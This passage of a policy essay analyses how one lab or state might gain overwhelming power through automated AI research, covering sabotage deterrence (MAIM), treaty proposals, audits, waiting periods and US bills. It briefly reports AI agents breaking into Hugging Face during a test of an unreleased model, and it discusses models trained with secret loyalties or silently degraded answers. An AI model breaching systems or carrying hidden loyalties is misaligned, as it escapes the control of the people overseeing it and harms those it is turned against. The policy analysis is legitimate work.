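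In the endgame Inc. Russia describes, the developer becomes rich enough to stop others from getting computing power. It could, for instance, buy most of the world's new chips and refuse to rent them to competitors. Competition authorities might object, but the company would not have to hack or attack anyone. An economic lead could therefore achieve some of what people usually imagine would require a weapon, at least against developers that rely on the same suppliers.

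No single state is in charge of any of the three, but a government could nationalise the winning company, dominate the consortium or ignore the inspectorate.

Altman also complained that hardly any of the existing proposals for limiting the speed of AI development are workable. OpenAI reportedly hopes to choose among the endgames within a year, but he told staff that it must not fall behind its competitors in the meantime. Even if a company sincerely prefers an inspectorate, it can make the third endgame more likely by racing until the inspectorate exists.

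According to one of the sources, some employees also took his remark about the "Eliezer plan" as a dig at Anthropic. Anthropic's published plan is to automate alignment research, not to disable anyone's chips. If the source is right, rivals may already suspect that a lab planning to automate alignment research would use its power against them.

### Why a threatened state might strike first

A state has more to lose than a company does. It cannot resist a rival that has already gained a decisive strategic advantage, so it has to act while sabotage still works. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.

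Let q be the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage if left alone, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and D how much the threatened state would lose. If C is the expected cost of sabotage, including possible retaliation, then sabotage is worthwhile for that state when

$$q \times s \times D > C$$

If q is 20%, s is 50% and D is 100, the state will accept losses of up to 10. If the rival's research speeds up and q rises to 60%, the state will accept losses of up to 30, so it becomes willing to risk a more serious conflict even if the rival has made no threat.

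Waiting would give the state better evidence about q, but s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, may fall. The rival could improve its defences, move copies of its model to other data centres or develop systems able to repel any cyberattack. If the state expects s to drop from 50% to 10% within six months, it has reason to act before it is certain.

The leading project can predict this and may respond by hiding its work, spreading out its chips or hurrying to finish. Each response makes the rival more afraid. Two governments that only want to avoid being dominated could reach a crisis this way, especially if automated research leaves them weeks instead of years to understand each other.

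Nuclear weapons both restrain and encourage pre-emption. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres is extremely dangerous, which raises C. But Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. A state that feared losing its deterrent would have another reason to act before that happened.

They distinguish this complete "strategic monopoly" from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its opponents but cannot stop a nuclear attack. A sudden cyberattack on a country's infrastructure could provide subnuclear dominance. A rival might use sabotage to prevent even that, so the danger of pre-emption could begin well before anyone is close to a decisive strategic advantage.

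### Mutual sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed. If one state aggressively tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and eventually escalate to bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is already easy enough for MAIM to describe the present situation, even if no government has announced it as policy.

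Nuclear retaliation comes after someone has used a weapon, whereas MAIM has to stop a project before it has harmed anyone, so it depends much more on predictions. To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" considers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) more realistic than a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want some of the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, such as advanced hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites could easily find its main site and China would not wait for the result before responding.

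Critics have raised objections to the idea over detection, red lines and escalation. A giant new data centre is easy to see, but its owner could use the same chips to serve customers, study alignment or develop much stronger AI. Automated research could also speed up through software alone, without new buildings. If it ran at ten times today's pace, a project would make 20 months' worth of present-day progress in the two months a spy agency might take to confirm its suspicions.

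False alarms could be common too. Suppose 2% of large AI facilities are being used in a bid for dominance, and a spy agency correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A state that attacked every flagged facility would hit a harmless project about five times out of six. A lab running thousands of automated alignment researchers would be an obvious candidate for a false alarm.

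Red lines are hard to set because AI research is becoming automated gradually. A rival state could decide that it must act once AI leads 50%, 90% or 100% of a project's research. It would have to attack ordinary companies if it chose a low threshold, and might act too late if it chose a high one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that defining escalation thresholds is an open-ended problem with no purely technical solution.

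Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. If each attack delays the rival by two months, the attacker has to strike six times a year to keep the project stalled. If each strike carries an independent 5% risk of war, the chance of war within a year is about 26%. The victim would also have time to harden its systems, and it might retaliate against the attacker's AI projects, power stations or satellites. Governments have much less experience controlling such exchanges than signalling about nuclear weapons.

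A defender of MAIM can answer that deterrence doesn't require perfect detection. A government might abandon a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars if it expected even a 30% chance of losing it. MAIM also requires less trust than a treaty, since each state relies on its own spies and hackers. MAIM may be enough to discourage an openly declared race for world domination, but it is much less convincing as a way to stop a company whose ordinary research turns into an intelligence explosion before anyone has decided to seek domination.

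MAIM would also pressure the controller of an automated alignment researcher to reveal how it uses the system, because foreign states have less reason to attack if they believe the controller can't do secret capabilities research. But the controller may decide that secrecy is safer, particularly if rivals could use what they learn to plan better sabotage.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

An agreement is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries each value dominating the other at 10, being dominated at −20, and a deal that stops the race at 0. If each has a 50% chance of winning, racing is worth −5 on average, so both prefer the deal. If one country's chance rises to 90%, racing is worth 7 to it on average, so it will refuse the deal. In this example, a country prefers racing once its chance of winning passes two thirds.

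A country's decision to accept an agreement depends more on how likely it thinks it is to win than on its real chances. If two rival countries are each 70% confident of winning, both will refuse, although at least one must be overconfident. Any agreement also has to offer something to a country that is already ahead, such as confidence that its lead will not end in disaster or provoke an attack.

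The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI progress, possibly for decades. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

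The treaty would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover repeating the training of several models that were available in 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. People could keep using existing models.

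To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose doing this with sales records, electricity use, inspections and information from spies and whistleblowers. Under their proposal, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most small businesses and universities.

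Limits on chips would fail if research continued, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. A single discovery can also reduce it suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress.

The treaty would therefore restrict research on more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them. They point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons, which partly answers Wentworth's pessimism. But research on a new training method looks much more like ordinary office work than building a bomb does, and automated researchers can't be relied on to report their employer.

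If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, its members could disrupt the country's project by other means. The treaty keeps some of the same threats as MAIM, but it would give inspectors and diplomats a chance to settle a dispute first and set a shared rule for what counts as a violation. The proposal includes both verification and the threat of force, which Hendrycks and colleagues criticise moratoriums for lacking.

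Scher and colleagues consider the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. They reply that this plan might work if companies were far more careful, but that relying on it would be "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones increases the danger. The plan also requires early systems to be either aligned already or controlled firmly enough that people can get useful work from them anyway. Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will achieve either, or be able to tell whether they have.

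They add that even a quick solution to alignment would leave the problems of mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power unsolved. This is probably the better reply to someone who thinks alignment research is going well, because it doesn't depend on how hard alignment is.

The proposal leaves some room for automated alignment research. Each training run in Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers used less than a thousandth of the computation that would require approval. Existing models could continue this kind of work during a halt. The research restrictions might still forbid some of it, because a new method for making models behave well can also make them more capable.

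The proposal's focus on limiting training is less adequate now than when it was written. Scher and colleagues chose that focus because they wanted to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. They warned that once such systems existed, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would be more invasive. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were already doing a large share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed now would probably have to monitor that work as well.

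Critics also worry that a worldwide system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. Their argument has some merit, but the treaty would give great power over everyone else to the United States and China, the only initial members of its executive council. Other countries might reasonably demand seats before letting inspectors in.

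Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. They proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that could develop into a full agreement.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Governments had begun to discuss the early steps but not a halt. At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Addressing the Security Council the next day, he called for agreement on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify their risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for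 cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

France had already gathered a smaller group of about 50 participants, including national leaders and heads of AI companies, who met on 9 November and produced the Paris Call. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories will develop a common framework for evaluating advanced AI, publish non-sensitive results and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders test their models and to create ways to shut them down. These promises cover the developers' own models, so they do not bind a developer who refuses to sign.

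OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call, but the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists six countries that signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Neither China nor the United States, which sent its treasury secretary to the talks, is among them. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

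Many people inside the companies want their governments to go further. The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* requests tools for slowing automated research. These tools would be useful under almost any treaty, because a government can't credibly promise to slow down if it can't check whether its own companies have done so. But the letter asks only for preparation, and its signatories can't make commitments on behalf of their employers.

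OpenAI's management made its own proposal on 30 November in the post *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

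OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make it easier to draw a red line. But a model with a better score isn't necessarily more dangerous, and a lab could make a modest model more dangerous by giving it powerful tools. Inspectors would also need to see the models that labs keep for internal use.

The US position is still the largest obstacle to a treaty led by Washington and Beijing. In September, President Trump gathered leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want development to continue at full speed, while executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have asked for a slowdown.

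Even if governments meet Guterres's deadline, the framework will not be ready until about November 2027. If the leading companies' expectations are right, AI systems may by then be able to develop their successors without people.

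## What could prevent one company or state from using the system to gain overwhelming power?

An international agreement may come too late to restrain the first project that automates its own research. Safeguards inside that project or in its country's laws could take effect sooner. They are meant to limit what the controller does with the system, spread its benefits, or change who controls it. Few, if any, depend on rejecting premise 1 of the objection, that the skills are general.

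### Reserving the system's labour for safety work

A company could promise to use its automated researchers only for alignment, or to give alignment a fixed share of their time. This promise targets premise 2, because the researchers would still have general skills but the company would not use those skills to build a lead. To make the promise credible, the company could label every job on its chips as safety or capabilities work and let an auditor compare the labels with its computing records.

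OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power it was promised, which suggests that a budget is worth little unless someone audits it. Chan and colleagues come close to proposing an audited budget when they suggest that companies report how they divide research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. But they want these figures to estimate the returns to research effort, and companies would not have to report how much of the work was for safety.

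An auditor can accurately count the hours that chips were used, but can less easily tell what they were used for. Suppose 1% of the jobs that a company labels as safety work are really capabilities research. An auditor who inspects 300 jobs at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one mislabelled job. If the auditor recognises only one in ten of the mislabelled jobs they inspect, the chance of catching the company falls to 26%. Some capabilities research would hardly need to be disguised as safety work, because teaching a model not to cheat on its tasks makes it both safer and more useful.

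This restriction would slow the company down, and if it acted alone, a careless rival might overtake it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests a version that could apply to every leading company. If the pace of automated research had to be controlled, the government would specify the point at which such research was likely to pose severe risks. Companies past that point would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes and grants of computing power as ways to support more alignment research.

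### Publishing alignment results but not capability methods

A leading project can make its rivals less dangerous by giving away its alignment methods, which addresses premise 5. This is part of what *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and uses hiring to put pressure on competitors. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them.

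Deciding what counts as an alignment result is difficult. A test that detects deception mostly helps with safety. A training method that keeps a system working faithfully on a project for weeks would also help with safety, but it would produce a much better capabilities researcher too. If the company published the test and kept the training method, its rivals could discover that their systems were deceptive without knowing how to fix them. Rivals can check a published method by trying it, but they can't know what the company left out.

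Fist and colleagues think the companies have become too secretive. In 2020 OpenAI published the design and training recipe of GPT-3, and in 2022 Google published detailed measurements of how models improve with more computing power and data. Fist and colleagues argue that most leading American and Chinese companies probably already know this sort of general information, so publishing it again would not shift the balance between them. They would make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. They want the law to make companies publish information about how they manage risks, what has gone wrong, and how they intend their models to behave, but not their science.

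Selective publication does little to prevent the concentration of power and may make it worse. Keeping capability methods private protects the leader's head start, so selective publication strengthens premise 2 even as it weakens premise 5. The company also has a commercial reason to decide that its most valuable discoveries are too dangerous to share.

### Selling outsiders any model the company uses itself

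Cotra considers two ways to limit a leading company's power. The first is to keep several companies at the same level, but a tighter race would leave them less time for alignment, and nobody could arrange it precisely. She is more interested in the second, which is to require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The leader would then have no exclusive workforce with which to build a lead or turn it into power, so the rule works against premises 2 and 3.

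A company that sold equal access to its model would still have advantages over its customers. It would have more chips, and it could set a price that only a few customers could afford. It could also give its own staff better tools or let the model think for longer on their questions. Cotra wants a third party to verify compliance, and that party would have to check all of this as well as whether the company was selling the same model its staff used.

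Cotra's rule would also prevent a company from telling the public that a model was too dangerous to release while using it to pull further ahead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the programs that detect misuse. Under the rule, Anthropic would have to stop using those models internally too. But a company's safety researchers would then lose their best tool, or else the company would release the model before it was ready. An exemption for safety research would bring back the problem of disguised jobs.

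### Training the system to obey the law

Cotra's other remedy is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. This remedy challenges premise 4 most directly, because the controller could no longer use the system for anything it liked. For example, the system would refuse an order from the chief executive to break into a rival's network.

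A law-abiding system would not refuse to do something harmful but legal. A company can become very powerful by buying most of the world's new chips or by supplying advice that officials come to depend on, and the system could help with both. Legislators would have to forbid the worst uses before anyone attempted them.

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring a government's AI systems to follow the law. This would help where courts and legislatures can overrule the head of government, but it would barely constrain a ruler who can change the law at will. It would also give foreign governments little protection, because each country's systems would presumably follow that country's own laws.

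Fist and colleagues propose that Congress require companies to publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Outsiders could then see whether a model was supposed to put the law first, but they could not tell from the document whether the company had trained it that way. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, which would be harder than checking the documents. Requiring the system to obey the law would probably slow research less than the other restrictions, since nearly all AI research is legal.

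### Putting auditors inside the company

All these rules need someone who can see what the company is doing. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify what companies must measure. They want companies to report to governments and independent auditors on their internal use of AI, including what share of research contributions comes from AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how managers decide to give internal systems a wider role. These reports would make it harder for a company to open up a large lead secretly (premise 2) or for one person to take control unnoticed (premise 4), although somebody would still have to act on the information.

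Chan and colleagues also suggest evaluating systems before companies use them internally, and placing permanent auditors inside some companies. The United States already has resident inspectors at nuclear power stations and a federal agency that supervises national banks. Permanent auditors would be especially useful if research accelerated. At ten times today's pace, the three months between quarterly inspections would contain as much progress as 30 months do now.

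Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the evaluators have not received all the access this implies, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. thezvi also doubts that written risk reports will be enough, since a company could game them fairly easily. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its own policy.

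Auditors also need protection from the company they audit. A California law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Inspections would take some staff time but otherwise barely slow research. The bigger drawback is weaker security, because every auditor with an employee's access is another person a spy could bribe or deceive.

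### Sharing control

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. Letting others use a system would reduce its owner's advantage. Several companies or states could also control it jointly, so that no member could train a new model, or use an existing one for a sensitive purpose, without the others' approval. The power in premise 4 would then belong to a group whose members might restrain one another.

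How well joint control works depends on the voting rule. Suppose five governments run the system, and each has an independent 20% chance of supporting an abuse of it. If three votes are enough, the abuse goes ahead about 6% of the time. If all five must agree, it goes ahead about 0.03% of the time. But requiring unanimity also makes legitimate actions harder to approve. If each government has a 90% chance of supporting an urgent and legitimate safety measure, it would pass 99% of the time under the three-vote rule and only 59% of the time under unanimity. Allies also tend to vote together, which would make both rules less protective against abuse than these figures suggest.

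The members of a jointly controlled project could verify one another's conduct if each had its own technical staff on the project. The project would move more slowly, because members would have to negotiate decisions that a chief executive could make in an afternoon, and each member would bring its own security weaknesses. Unlike domestic rules, joint control by rival states could reassure a foreign government that would otherwise fear domination, but it would require the states most suspicious of one another to take part.

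Within one country, a milder safeguard would be to put outsiders on the company's board. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would give seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The other directors could easily outvote these three, but the three would see things that management might prefer to hide. Jayapal would also forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, so a company that tried to seize power would depend on a supplier able to cut it off. Her proposal is a framework and not yet a bill.

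### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would combine several of these ideas. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
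- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every company would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, on the model of bank supervision.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
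- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Because safety work is exempt from the wait, a new model would work only on safety for its first two or three months, which would temporarily reserve its labour for that purpose. This would be easier for an auditor to enforce than a permanent budget, since any capabilities work by the new model during that time would be a violation. The auditor would still have to recognise capabilities work that the company described as safety research.

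Anthropic now waits 14 days, a shorter period than Amodei wants the law to require, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Constantin reports that the company has also delayed the initial training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Diario TI notes that he describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

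In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the waiting period using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because the company's existing models are only slightly worse than the new one and can continue the research during the wait. Gould and Bostock conclude that the plan would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

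The wait could still reduce the leader's power, because a lead of a given length puts a company less far ahead when research is slower. If the rule limited every company to five times today's pace instead of ten, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of present-day progress instead of 30.

### Would such rules favour incumbents?

Fist and colleagues give five criteria for any intervention. It should:

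- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out to be harmless;
- avoid putting more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

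A compulsory waiting period meets most of these criteria fairly well. It covers only research on future models, so customers could still use the new model if the company released it, and it applies to careless companies as well as cautious ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait does worse on the fourth criterion because competitors don't have to copy it. The plan as a whole does worst on the fifth, since an agency would set the permitted levels of capability and could stop a company from training a model.

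Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the rules are aimed only at frontier labs, which can afford large legal teams. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks this would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' safety concerns are sincere, but points out that the labs also face cheaper competitors. Mozilla reported in September that the best downloadable models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

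Amodei would exempt smaller companies from the rules, but a start-up would lose that protection on reaching the frontier, when the incumbents would have most reason to fear it. If fewer companies competed at the frontier, there would be fewer systems able to defend against the leader's. An independent regulator could reduce this problem by helping newcomers meet the rules or charging them less for tests.

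Anthropic's lobbying has also given critics reason for suspicion. In October, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill the company was showing to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The November plan is considerably tougher, because it would let regulators block training and internal use, which would hurt Anthropic considerably. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). An effective ban would not favour incumbents, because nobody could legally build superintelligence.

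### What is in force, and what would reach an internal system?

Most of the restraints on American labs in December 2026 are voluntary. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) notes that the order placed no binding limits on how they develop AI. The September accord between President Trump and the heads of the leading companies includes internal and external safety audits, but it is also voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since given the companies until 31 December to hire external auditors.

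California has gone further. It passed a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state implements it will affect AI policy around the world. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed the law on auditors and another, SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI safety. In November he released recommendations, not yet enacted, that would let the state order emergency shutdowns and cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

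Three major bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None is law. They differ most in how they treat a system that a company uses but does not release, and an automated alignment researcher would probably begin as such a system.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Would it reach a system used only inside a lab? |
|---|---|---|
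| Anthropic's 14-day wait | In use, voluntary | Yes, but Anthropic can abandon it |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Yes in the July version, mainly through reports |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Doubtful, because companies need approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, through tests before internal use and limits on growth |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | No, it covers only systems offered to others |

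The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to explain how they weigh risks before using a model internally. According to Fist and colleagues, companies would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The regulator would learn a good deal about an internal system, but Hashim and colleagues find that the revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards.

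The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company seeking a decisive strategic advantage might not want to release its best system, so this requirement could fail to cover the most dangerous case.

The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. That breach began in a test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

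The SAFE AI Act would do the most to regulate systems that companies use internally. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before anyone used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues report that the regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Violators would face civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026).

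Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028. By then, at the current rate, software improvements would have made training about 16 times more efficient, and the companies expect AI to be able to develop its successors before the end of 2028. Congress is also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven related bills approved by a House committee had reached a vote of the full House. Democrats will control Congress from January, but AP reports that Trump still favours self-policing.

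### Weakening a monopoly without arming everyone

Cotra's sales rule and most forms of shared control would give more people access to the system. Wider access makes it harder for one company to overpower everyone else, but more likely that someone will use the system to design a virus or attack a power grid.

Suppose a single holder of the system has a 10% chance of seizing power, each additional independent holder halves that chance, and every holder adds a 1% chance of catastrophic misuse. Adding these risks gives 11% with one holder, about 5% with four and 20% with twenty. If each holder instead adds a 3% chance of misuse, the safest number falls from four to two. Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but in this example a small group of holders is safer than either a monopoly or access for everyone.

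In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski argues for much wider access, at least for researchers. He wants public and private money to fund a research commons where scientists could work on leading models without joining a leading company. He thinks safety depends on correcting errors, and that more people would find more of them. He also objects to companies deciding who may compete with them. Anthropic once adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a rival system, but reversed the policy after researchers complained.

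His argument is convincing for inspecting models and looking for flaws in alignment methods. It is weaker for a system that can design weapons, because one malicious user could do more harm than thousands of honest users could repair. How people access the system therefore matters as much as how many people have access. If they use the model on the company's computers, the company can refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. This protects the public from misuse by customers but leaves those customers dependent on the company.

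A reasonable compromise would be to give full access to a few institutions with a duty to check the company, such as courts, legislative committees and independent auditors, and give everyone else a restricted version. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have systems good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses of AI. That may not require the abilities that would be most dangerous if misused.

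### Restraining a company by strengthening a government

Government supervision would make it much harder for a company to seize power, but the government would gain some of the power the company lost. Le Pogam criticizes Amodei for writing at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. This objection is serious because nonplus estimates that heads of government account for more than half of the risk of extreme power concentration.

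Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. For example, the president could appoint a loyal commerce secretary who blocks three companies' models and approves a fourth's. The favoured company would gain a lead without doing better research. It would also have a reason to give the president special access to its systems, and the public might see the arrangement as ordinary safety regulation.

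Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would have government employees test the models, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent organisations. Outside testers would make it harder for a president to invent a safety problem, but they might be easier for a company to influence. Whenever the regulator blocked a model, a court could require it to show its evidence, perhaps after an emergency order had already taken effect. All three bills would also leave stronger state laws in place, so California could still act if the federal government protected a favoured company.

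Governments could limit their own use of AI too. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one company could corrupt all the systems. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the different branches of government AI tools so they can check one another. A legislature with no AI of its own would struggle to supervise a president whose staff included thousands of AI lawyers and analysts.

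None of this would reassure foreign governments. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, and Fist and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead to gain more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. A longer lead would make it easier for American companies to slow down, but it would also bring the United States closer to the advantage that other countries fear.
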